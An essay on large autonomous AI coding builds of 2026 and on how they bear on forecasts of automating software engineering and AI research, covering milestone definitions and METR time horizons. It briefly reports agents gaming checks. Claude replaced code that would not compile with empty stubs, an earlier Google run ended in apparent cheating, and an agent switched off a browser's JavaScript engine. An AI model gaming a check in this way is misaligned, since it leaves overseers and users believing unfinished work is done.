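# What autonomous software builds show about automated engineering and AI research

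## The builds and how they were made

Since the start of 2026, AI agents have written a C compiler, web browsers and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and have rewritten a widely used program in another programming language. The runs lasted days or weeks, and people wrote little or none of the code. Work on this scale normally takes a team months. Lin's post for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gives projects of that length as the target. If agents can now finish such projects, how close are we to automating software engineering as a whole, and AI research, much of which consists of writing and running code?

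A *build* here is a large software project that AI agents carry out over many hours or days with little or no human coding.

### Agents, harnesses, verifiers and reinforcement learning

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes a coding agent when a surrounding program, called the *harness* (sometimes *scaffold*), runs the commands it writes and returns the output to the model as more text. This cycle repeats until the model or the harness ends it. The harness gives the model tools, tasks, memory, tests and rules for continuing or stopping.

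Ordinary coding agents stop after a while and wait for a person to reply. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini avoided this for the compiler that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Carlini used a short script that started a new session of Claude, the company's model, whenever one ended. A new session has no memory of the last, so Carlini instructed each agent to keep notes and progress files in the project for later agents to use.

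An endless loop is only useful if the agent can tell whether it is making progress. For this it needs a *verifier*, which is anything that automatically checks whether its work is right. The verifier is usually a test suite, a collection of small cases with known answers. It can also be an existing program that does the same job, whose output the agent can compare with its own. Carlini writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". For example, in one of the later builds, Claude was told to get every part of a program to compile. It replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which removed the compiler errors but left the program without those functions.

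Verifiers are used to train coding agents as well as to check their work during a build. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a test suite can do the scoring, a developer can repeat this on a very large scale without paying anyone to read the answers.

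### The compiler, the browser and Bun

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working without internet access, to write a C compiler from scratch in the language Rust that could compile Linux. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents. Their compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the cases in most compiler test suites.

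Claude's compiler also has defects. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produces slower code than GCC, the standard free compiler, does with none. Its assembler and linker, the tools for the last steps of making a program, were still buggy when Carlini wrote. One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, so GCC is used there instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these defects but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

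He had given earlier models the same task, which makes the compiler more informative than a single demonstration. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

Cursor's browser came a few weeks earlier, in January. Lin wanted to study how large numbers of agents work together, and chose a browser because it is enormous, well specified and easy to look at. Lin's post describes hundreds of agents working at once. *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by Willison (2026), gives a peak of about 2,000 agents and a total of nearly 30,000 commits, or saved changes. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, agents made the vast majority of those commits.

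Lin never meant the browser for everyday use. It could show Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because the engine was unfinished and an agent had switched it off. The agents also didn't write everything from scratch. They used one outside library for page layout and another for JavaScript, which Lin attributed to instructions that never specified how much they had to write themselves. The first release met scepticism because its automated builds were failing and it lacked build instructions. The programmer Simon Willison later tried the browser independently and found pages legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

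Bun, by contrast, already had users. It runs JavaScript outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and crashes and memory leaks kept coming back. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig, file by file, in 11 days in May. None of the first full draft worked. Sorting out its structure exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as their to-do list.

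Sumner merged the Rust version once Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted. On Linux the suite makes more than a million checks, so the evidence that the new program behaves like the old one is unusually strong. The suite still missed 19 regressions (features that had worked before and now did not), which had to be fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but mean different things. Anthropic, which owns Bun, has shipped the Rust version inside its own coding tool since June. The official release was out by September, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026). Bun is therefore better evidence of finished work than the compiler or the browser, but it is weaker evidence of agents working alone, since Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and having the process changed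 when it went wrong.

### Builds from the second half of 2026

The largest build by volume is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete Lean proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. A community of mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024. Claude followed an existing argument from a 1995 exposition, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who was formalising a more modern proof. The Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, in *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, reports that the Claude agents lost track of the project as it grew, until the researchers moved them to a platform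 designed for this kind of work.

In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution*, Cheng (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to write a C compiler of about 250,000 lines in a little over 120 hours, for $44 in model charges. The compiler passed all of one standard test suite and most of two others. Carlini's compiler, built six months earlier, cost over 400 times as much, although the two projects faced different tests and their prices are not directly comparable.

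*AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes a second browser, SWB, which Claude is building on a single developer's spare subscription. Rašić gives Claude a list of web pages that should work and refuses to make any technical decisions. Claude may not copy code from existing browsers, but it may run a test page in Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, and reproduce the behaviour. On the BBC's page, all 2,745 elements now sit within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. SWB runs JavaScript on its own engine, which Cursor's browser did not do in January. Rašić stepped in once as a manager, in the first days, because parallel agents kept editing the same files and undoing each other's progress. He ordered that only one agent work at a time.

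| Build (2026) | Model | Duration | Cost | Size | Result | Known faults or limits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser, January | GPT-5.2 | about a week | trillions of tokens | over 1 million lines | shows real web pages | JavaScript off, visible glitches, some borrowed libraries | Lin, Willison |
| Anthropic's C compiler, February | Claude Opus 4.6 | two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions | just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines | builds Linux 6.9 | slow output, buggy assembler and linker, needs GCC for one x86 stage | Carlini |
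| Bun, from Zig to Rust, May | Claude Fable 5, before release | 11 days | about $165,000 | about 1 million lines added | passes full test suite, in wide use | 19 regressions, now fixed; about 4% of code outside Rust's full safety checks | Sumner |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, September | internal Anthropic model | 11 days | about 6 billion output tokens | 13 million lines | complete checked proof | no new mathematics | Anthropic, 华尔街见闻 |
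| SWB browser, October to November | Claude Opus 5.5 with smaller models | seven weeks, continuing | $7,000–10,000 at list prices | 400,000 lines, plus 500,000 of tests | usable for everyday reading | weak on complex JavaScript applications, Linux only | Rašić |

Tokens are the fragments of text in which models read and write, and developers charge by them.

### What the builds have in common

All of these projects had a target that existed before the agents started. C has had compilers for half a century. Browsers have published specifications, which Lin put in the project's files, and an existing implementation in Chromium. The Bun agents had the original program to work from, and the Fermat agents had a proof that mathematicians accepted decades ago. Epoch AI, a research group, has built a benchmark on the same arrangement. In *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), models reimplement entire programs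 without access to the source code.

Each target also came with an easy way to check progress. Cursor's browser had the loosest check, which combined comparing screenshots with a correct image and relying on the strict Rust compiler. Lean is at the other extreme, since it leaves nothing to opinion. In a guide to moving code between languages, Anthropic lists the "built-in referee" among the reasons such work suits agents, which can work against an objective test for days without anyone judging quality. The guide's other example is a Python program that one employee turned into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no existing test suite that would carry over, so he ran seven realistic scenarios through both programs and treated every difference as a bug.

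And people made the harness, or chose it, and reworked it when the agents got stuck.

An OpenAI project had a less settled goal. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team built and shipped an internal product over five months without writing any code by hand. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time they would otherwise have needed. People directed the work throughout, and agents carried it out.

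It is hard to tell from a finished build how much of the code the model already knew, how long people would have taken to write it, or, even if it passes its tests, whether anyone could maintain it for years. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects reactions to Carlini's project, including the complaint that Claude had trained on the kind of code it was asked to produce. Cutting off internet access does not remove what a model learned in training. Sumner, who knows Bun better than anyone, thinks porting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, but this is only an estimate. Rašić has never looked at his browser's code and says he does not know how good it is.

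Some attempts also go unreported. In May Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that Google did not say how many tries it had taken to write, and that an earlier run had ended in apparent cheating. Google did not release the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues accept the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Carlini and Lin published their code and much about their failures, so the evidence for their builds is stronger, though both work for companies that sell coding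 agents.

On one reading, agents can already do engineering work that would take a team months, and each new model avoids some of the previous model's faults. Full automation of software engineering would then be near, and automation of AI research would follow soon after, because that research depends on software at every step.

On the other reading, the builds succeeded because people had set the goal beforehand and a machine could check every attempt, which are the conditions under which reinforcement learning works best. Much of engineering and most of research would then depend on choosing what to make and judging work that no test can check, and even a large compiler or port would be weak evidence about either.

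## What "fully automated" means in the forecasts

Whether full automation is near depends partly on how a forecaster defines it. Ajeya Cotra, who has published forecasts of AI progress since 2020, warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median date. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The milestones differ in the work they cover and in how much people may still contribute, and some also limit what the AI may cost.

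### Coding

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends on the arrival of a *superhuman coder*. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the leading AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 such agents, and if the work divided perfectly, they could do 900 times as much coding as 100 copies of its best engineer. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's specialty, but not coming up with experiments or deciding which to run.

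The AI Futures Project now mostly forecasts an easier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A footnote to its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more measurable version. Under that version, an AI qualifies if a company today could remove all its human coders, run the AI on 5% of its compute, and have its project go as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

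As defined, a superhuman coder does hundreds of times as much work as an Automated Coder, yet the AI Futures Project calls it only "somewhat stronger", probably because a given level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to run. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated that, at 2024's rate of progress, it would take six or seven months to go from matching human cost and speed to running 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed, though their ranges extended to three or four years.

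Even with an exact definition, people can disagree about how capable the AI must be. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says people "disagree wildly" about this. He and Jurkovic both estimated the *time horizon* a superhuman coder would need. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Lifland's median estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

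### AI research

Writing code is only part of AI research. A taxonomy by Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Building code and datasets is one category. The others are deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results.

Cotra defines milestones for a whole field of work by imagining that either the people or the machines disappear. In farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery and by 100% without people. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when work could continue without people at some pace, however slow. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the field up, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer. Earlier in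 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, since agents left to do all of it would get stuck within weeks, but she was not sure.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses Cotra's idea in his forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) defines *AI R&D parity* as the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than to go back to 2020-era AI. *Full automation* of AI research is a stricter milestone, at which firing all those people would slow the work by only about 5%. Cotra has used the same phrase for a slowdown of less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary.

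Parity is weaker than full automation because it only compares the loss from removing the people with the loss from removing the AI, and both can be very large. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, for example, is in effect parity for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects *coding uplift* (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work) to be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Suppose that the engineers produce one unit of code a day alone and 20 with AI. By the measurable definition, an AI that has only just qualified produces one unit a day without them. Either laying off the engineers or giving up the AI would therefore reduce the company's coding output by 95%. Presumably people would still be much better at a few of the hardest jobs, and the rest of the work would be held up without them. Full automation in Greenblatt's sense allows laying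 off the engineers to reduce output by only 5%.

A reader of the group's August 2026 update objected that a speed-up, however large, cannot show that AI could do the work without people. Under the definition, this is right, because an AI that makes engineers 20 times as fast but cannot do one essential job would produce nothing useful alone. The forecast assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding job, and uses the growth of uplift to estimate when.

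The AI Futures Project also has a milestone for research, the *superhuman AI researcher*. It must qualify as an Automated Coder. Using 1% of the company's compute, it must also match a staff of researchers, all as good as the company's best, at choosing experiments and learning from them. The group says this would make human researchers obsolete, so the milestone is closer to full automation than to parity.

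Greenblatt thinks the Automated Coder is more likely than AI R&D parity by any given year. One reader asked him why, since automating coding completely sounds harder. An Automated Coder only has to replace the coders, and the company keeps the people who choose the experiments, whereas parity also counts the loss of those people.

### Expert work in general, and OpenAI's goals

*Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, or TED-AI, would match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To make this measurable, the AI Futures Project imagines giving the AI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It only has to do 10% of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10%, using half of the country's AI compute.

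Greenblatt worries that this test is weaker than its authors intended. Few remote workers do frontier research, so an AI might pass even if top scientists were still better at research. He adds the condition that, physical work aside, an employer would prefer the AI to the best human expert in any reasonably important research field.

OpenAI describes its goals in terms of jobs. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an *automated research intern* by September. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

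OpenAI plans to build an *automated AI researcher* by March 2028. When the company announced the goal, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI now says the system will work "under human supervision". Neither version of the goal depends on what would happen if the people left, so OpenAI could meet both without reaching parity.

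### Three test cases

Three cases help clarify what "fully automated" means: a company whose AI writes all the code while people choose what to build, an AI that can replicate any existing program but cannot choose an experiment, and an AI that is better than the engineers but costs more than they do.

| Milestone | AI writes all the code, people choose what to build | AI replicates any program, cannot pick an experiment | AI is better than the engineers but costs more |
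|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | only if it is also fast and cheap enough | only if it also writes new programs, fast and cheaply | no |
| Automated Coder | yes, if it needs no engineers to direct it | only if it also writes new programs | depends on how much more |
| AI R&D parity | only if it could also choose passably | no | not from engineering alone |
| Full automation of AI research | no | no | not from engineering alone |
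| TED-AI | no | no | not from engineering alone |
| OpenAI's research intern | probably | not from replication alone | probably |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | possibly | no | not from engineering alone |

A company whose AI writes all the code has an Automated Coder if the people choosing what the AI works on are managers and researchers, and the agents need nothing from engineers. The OpenAI team that shipped a product without writing code by hand still directed its agents throughout, and much of that direction was engineering. A company that relies on engineers in this way does not have an Automated Coder, because without them its agents might write a great deal of useless code. Whether a company has reached parity depends on how well its AI would choose what to work on without people. A fast enough AI might get more research done than people could without AI, even if its choices were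 mediocre. The company has not reached full automation as long as people's choices are worth more than 5% of its progress.

The replicating AI would struggle to reach either coding milestone because much of an AI company's code has no original to copy. Its inability to choose experiments doesn't matter for those milestones, which leave that choice to people. But it would fail at parity even if it could write any new program from a description, because research would stop once nobody was left to decide what to try.

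The measurable definition of the Automated Coder limits the AI to 5% of the company's compute, regardless of what the engineers earn. If a company spends far more on chips than on salaries, an AI could therefore meet this definition while costing more than the engineers it replaces. An AI that needed 15% of the compute to match the engineers would fail the measurable definition, but it could still meet the plain one if the company preferred it to the engineers. It could not be a superhuman coder, which has to do far more work on the same 5%.

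### What the C compiler would have to show

Lifland and Jurkovic broke the path to a superhuman coder into steps. An early step is to complete a wide variety of month-long software projects 80% of the time, given clear instructions and tests. Carlini's compiler, at 100,000 lines, is larger than the projects they had in mind for this step, but it is a single project, so it doesn't show that AI can complete a wide variety of projects or succeed 80% of the time.

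The next step is to make large changes to codebases of more than 500,000 lines, which is closer to what the Bun agents did. After that, the AI gets no tests, only a vague description of what to deliver. To demonstrate this, the compiler agents would have had to start from something like a request to make C programs run on a new chip, and work out what counted as success. The remaining steps are to handle several interdependent projects, including the company's own training code, and then to do all this at the required speed and price.

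An Automated Coder could be much slower, but it would have to do everything Anthropic's engineers do. Carlini built the agents' harness, and new features and fixes kept breaking the compiler. To count towards this milestone, a build would need agents that set up their own harness and keep the program working for years as its users' needs change.

To reach AI R&D parity, agents would have to decide for themselves that a compiler was worth building, perhaps because it would make training cheaper, and make enough good decisions of this kind that research went faster with AI alone than with people alone. A better compiler on its own would bring them little closer to parity. Full automation would require that Anthropic's research would hardly slow down if its researchers left. TED-AI would also require AI to do expert work in fields far from software, such as law or biology.

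The compiler build comes closest to OpenAI's research intern. A person set a well-defined task that would have taken a skilled worker more than a few days, and the agents carried it out. To match the intern, they would have to do the same with research tasks, such as running an experiment and interpreting the result correctly.

### Why subtracting median dates misleads

Forecasters usually publish a median date for each milestone. Subtracting one median from another usually overestimates the typical time between the two milestones, because the forecasts are *right-skewed*. They put most of the probability on fairly early dates and spread the rest over a long tail of much later ones.

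Suppose milestone A will take one, two or six years to arrive, and the step from A to a later milestone B will also take one, two or six years. In each case the three durations are equally likely, and the length of the step doesn't depend on how long A took. Each has a median of two years. The total wait for B has nine equally likely values: 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years. Their median is seven years. Subtracting A's median from B's therefore gives a gap of five years, although the median step is only two. This happens because each stage has only a one in three chance of taking six years, but the chance that at least one of them does is five in nine.

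Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years. Skew explains only part of this difference. The shorter figure is also conditional on parity arriving before 2035, and Greenblatt expects that the sooner parity arrives, the faster TED-AI will follow.

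## How much a successful build proves

Before any of these builds appeared, some forecasters expected full automation within a few years and others expected it much later. How far a build should move either group depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing such a build by now if automation is near, divided by the chance if automation is far off. If the build was equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and neither group should change its forecast.

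Bayes' rule turns the likelihood ratio into a new forecast. Someone who gives automation a 20% chance of arriving within two years has odds of 1 to 4. A build with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%, and one with a ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 4, or 71%. Actual updates can be small. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2. This update reflects everything he had learned in early 2026, including new models that beat his expectations and signs of a large increase in training compute, so Carlini's compiler accounts for only part of it.

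The ratio also depends on what a forecaster expected beforehand. A sceptic who expected agents to build compilers long before they could do the rest of engineering learns little when an agent builds one. Greenblatt learned more, because he had not expected agents to finish such large tasks yet.

Forecasters also cannot treat each new build as separate evidence. Five independent builds with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 7.6. But nearly all of this year's builds had an existing target and an automatic check. Once one build had shown that agents do well under those conditions, the others were less surprising, whether automation is near or far.

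### Unpublished failures, chosen targets and remembered code

Suppose agents would complete a certain build 60% of the time if automation is near and 20% of the time if it is far off. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 3. Now suppose the company makes ten attempts and publishes only a success. It would almost certainly have a success to publish if automation is near, but it would also have one 89% of the time if automation is far off, so the ratio falls to 1.1.

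Google did not say how many tries its operating system took, so readers can't tell whether it was a lucky run. Carlini's account is more useful because it includes what earlier models did with the same task, though outsiders still don't know which other projects Anthropic tried and dropped. Greenblatt repeated his very large software tasks with different prompts and harness settings and generally got similar results, which is some evidence that large builds do not depend on a lucky run.

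A company could publish every attempt and still choose a target that suits its agents. Projects like the C compiler come with a specification and tests, so agents might complete 90% of them if automation is near and 70% even if it is far off. A success would then be only about 1.3 times as likely if automation is near as if it is far off. The build is good evidence that agents can do similar projects, but automation also depends on the rest of the work. Benchmarks have the same problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks a machine must mark as pass or fail tend to leave out the messier parts of real work.

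A model's memory of its training data can also make a successful build likely even when automation is far off. An agent trained on dozens of C compilers might be able to write another, but not a new kind of program that is equally complex. Greenblatt says that some of the large projects he has seen had no solution online, which rules out this explanation for them. But he keeps his own test projects secret, so nobody else can check how hard they were or how well the agents did.

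Each weakness needs a different remedy. Publishing every attempt would reveal hidden failures, and using targets that have never been online would keep the model from relying on memory. To avoid hand-picked targets, researchers would have to sample tasks from the work engineers actually do, but much of that work has no test to score it.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. In this benchmark, an agent rebuilds programs without their source code. MirrorCode uses a fixed list of 25 programs rather than a single showcase, which Epoch AI says range from Unix utilities and compression tools to interpreters and cryptography. The agent has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees, so it cannot pass by storing the answers to the visible tests.

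Many coding benchmarks allow an agent only $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode allows far more. In one run, a model worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to build its version of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a little-used command for dates. They fail under a strict pass mark, but Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

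All the targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped. Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to code a model has never seen.

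For its leaderboard, Epoch AI uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents write each one in two languages, usually Go and Ada, and try each of the resulting 30 tasks three times. Ada has much less public code than Go, so agents have less to copy from memory. Each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run would not qualify. Epoch AI does not consider the benchmark fully solved.

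MirrorCode uses a fixed list of tasks and repeated attempts, so failures lower a model's score instead of going unreported. It does much less to correct for the choice of targets, because every task is to copy a program whose correct output is already known. Its results can show whether the showcase builds are typical of projects like them, but not how agents do on projects that have no original to copy.

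### How METR fits a time horizon

Epoch AI's estimate for gotree ranges from two to 17 weeks, a more than eightfold difference. METR tries to measure human working time directly and uses it to compare very different kinds of tasks on one scale.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data files, working out the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulator 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

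METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average.) Where it has no successful attempt, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve as a logistic function, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). METR chooses the h and β that make the model's observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever the slope.

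In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Carlini's compiler, has a horizon of almost exactly 12 hours. A slope of about 0.6 is consistent with the other figures in that analysis. With these values, the formula gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task, 30% for a 48-hour task and 14% for a 240-hour task.

A 240-hour task is six weeks' work, and on this curve a model with a 12-hour horizon completes one in seven tasks of that length. Someone who gave it seven such tasks would have about a two in three chance of seeing at least one success, assuming the outcomes were independent. This extrapolates far beyond METR's suite, which had no tasks over 30 hours, but it shows why one solved task does not establish a 50% horizon of the same length. We would need the model's results on many tasks of about that length,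 including its failures.

A model can also succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A showcase may come from the third that the model always gets right.

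A build can look longer than it is on METR's scale if we count the time the agents spent or add up pieces of work that people could do separately. METR's time horizon counts the hours a person would need, so the two weeks that Carlini's agents worked are not the length of their task. METR would also treat a thousand unrelated one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of Bun's first draft was closer to a set of separate short tasks, because the agents translated it file by file. Making the translated files work together was a longer task in METR's sense, since each fix could expose new problems elsewhere.

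### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and their time horizons had become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks.

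In November METR published results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, and these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also examined work that is harder to score.

The doubling time in the original paper was about seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in under ten months, around September 2027.

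The rate of growth is probably more reliable than the horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

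Errors that differ between short and long tasks could still distort the trend. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster than the people METR hired, but would save little time on the short ones. If so, horizons have grown more slowly than METR reports. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the opposite direction, which the available data could not test. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it underestimated how long those tasks would take the others it hired, and horizons have grown faster than it reports.

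Witkin also objects that the original study had only about three successful human attempts per task in its main set, mostly by people from METR's professional network. METR paid participants by the hour, and although it offered bonuses for speed, Witkin thinks most would still have earned more by working slowly. METR's own data support the worry that its human times are too long. On a few problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held more widely, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who already knew the code between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

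Doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, because OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time.

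The choice of tasks matters most, according to METR. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, so memorisation may not be the cause. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks, mostly about optimising code, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. METR suspects that a few tasks have a large effect on the result.

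### The gap on easily checked tasks

If a few optimisation tasks can change a horizon this much, a suite consisting only of tasks that suit agents might give a very different number. Greenblatt has tried to estimate the difference for *easily checked tasks*, which are software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results can be verified easily and automatically. In March he estimated that the 50% horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and he thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4.

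Multiplying METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 by 20 gives 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. Greenblatt's old factor of 4 would have given 48 hours, just over one week, and a factor of 100 would give 30 weeks. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters almost as much as the choice of factor, since multiplying the ends of its confidence interval by 20 gives a range from under three weeks to 33 weeks.

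On an easily checked task, the agent can run the check itself while it works and use the result to correct its mistakes. This explains why the gap is so large even though METR's tasks also have automatic scoring.

The factor of 20 is Greenblatt's judgement rather than the result of a fit. He based it on Carlini's compiler, some results in computer security, then-unpublished work by METR and Epoch AI, and his own experiments. In two of these experiments, he gave agents software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities or told them to keep going. They completed what he considered 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. One result nearly matched or even beat a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked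 likely to be impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

It isn't clear how to count results like these. They show that agents can do months of useful work, but a time horizon depends on whether the agent finishes the task, and by that standard both projects might count as failures. Some of the other evidence consists of showcases, which probably overrepresent successes. Measuring the gap properly would require timing people on easily checked projects of many lengths and recording how often agents complete them. MirrorCode comes closest, but its human times are estimates.

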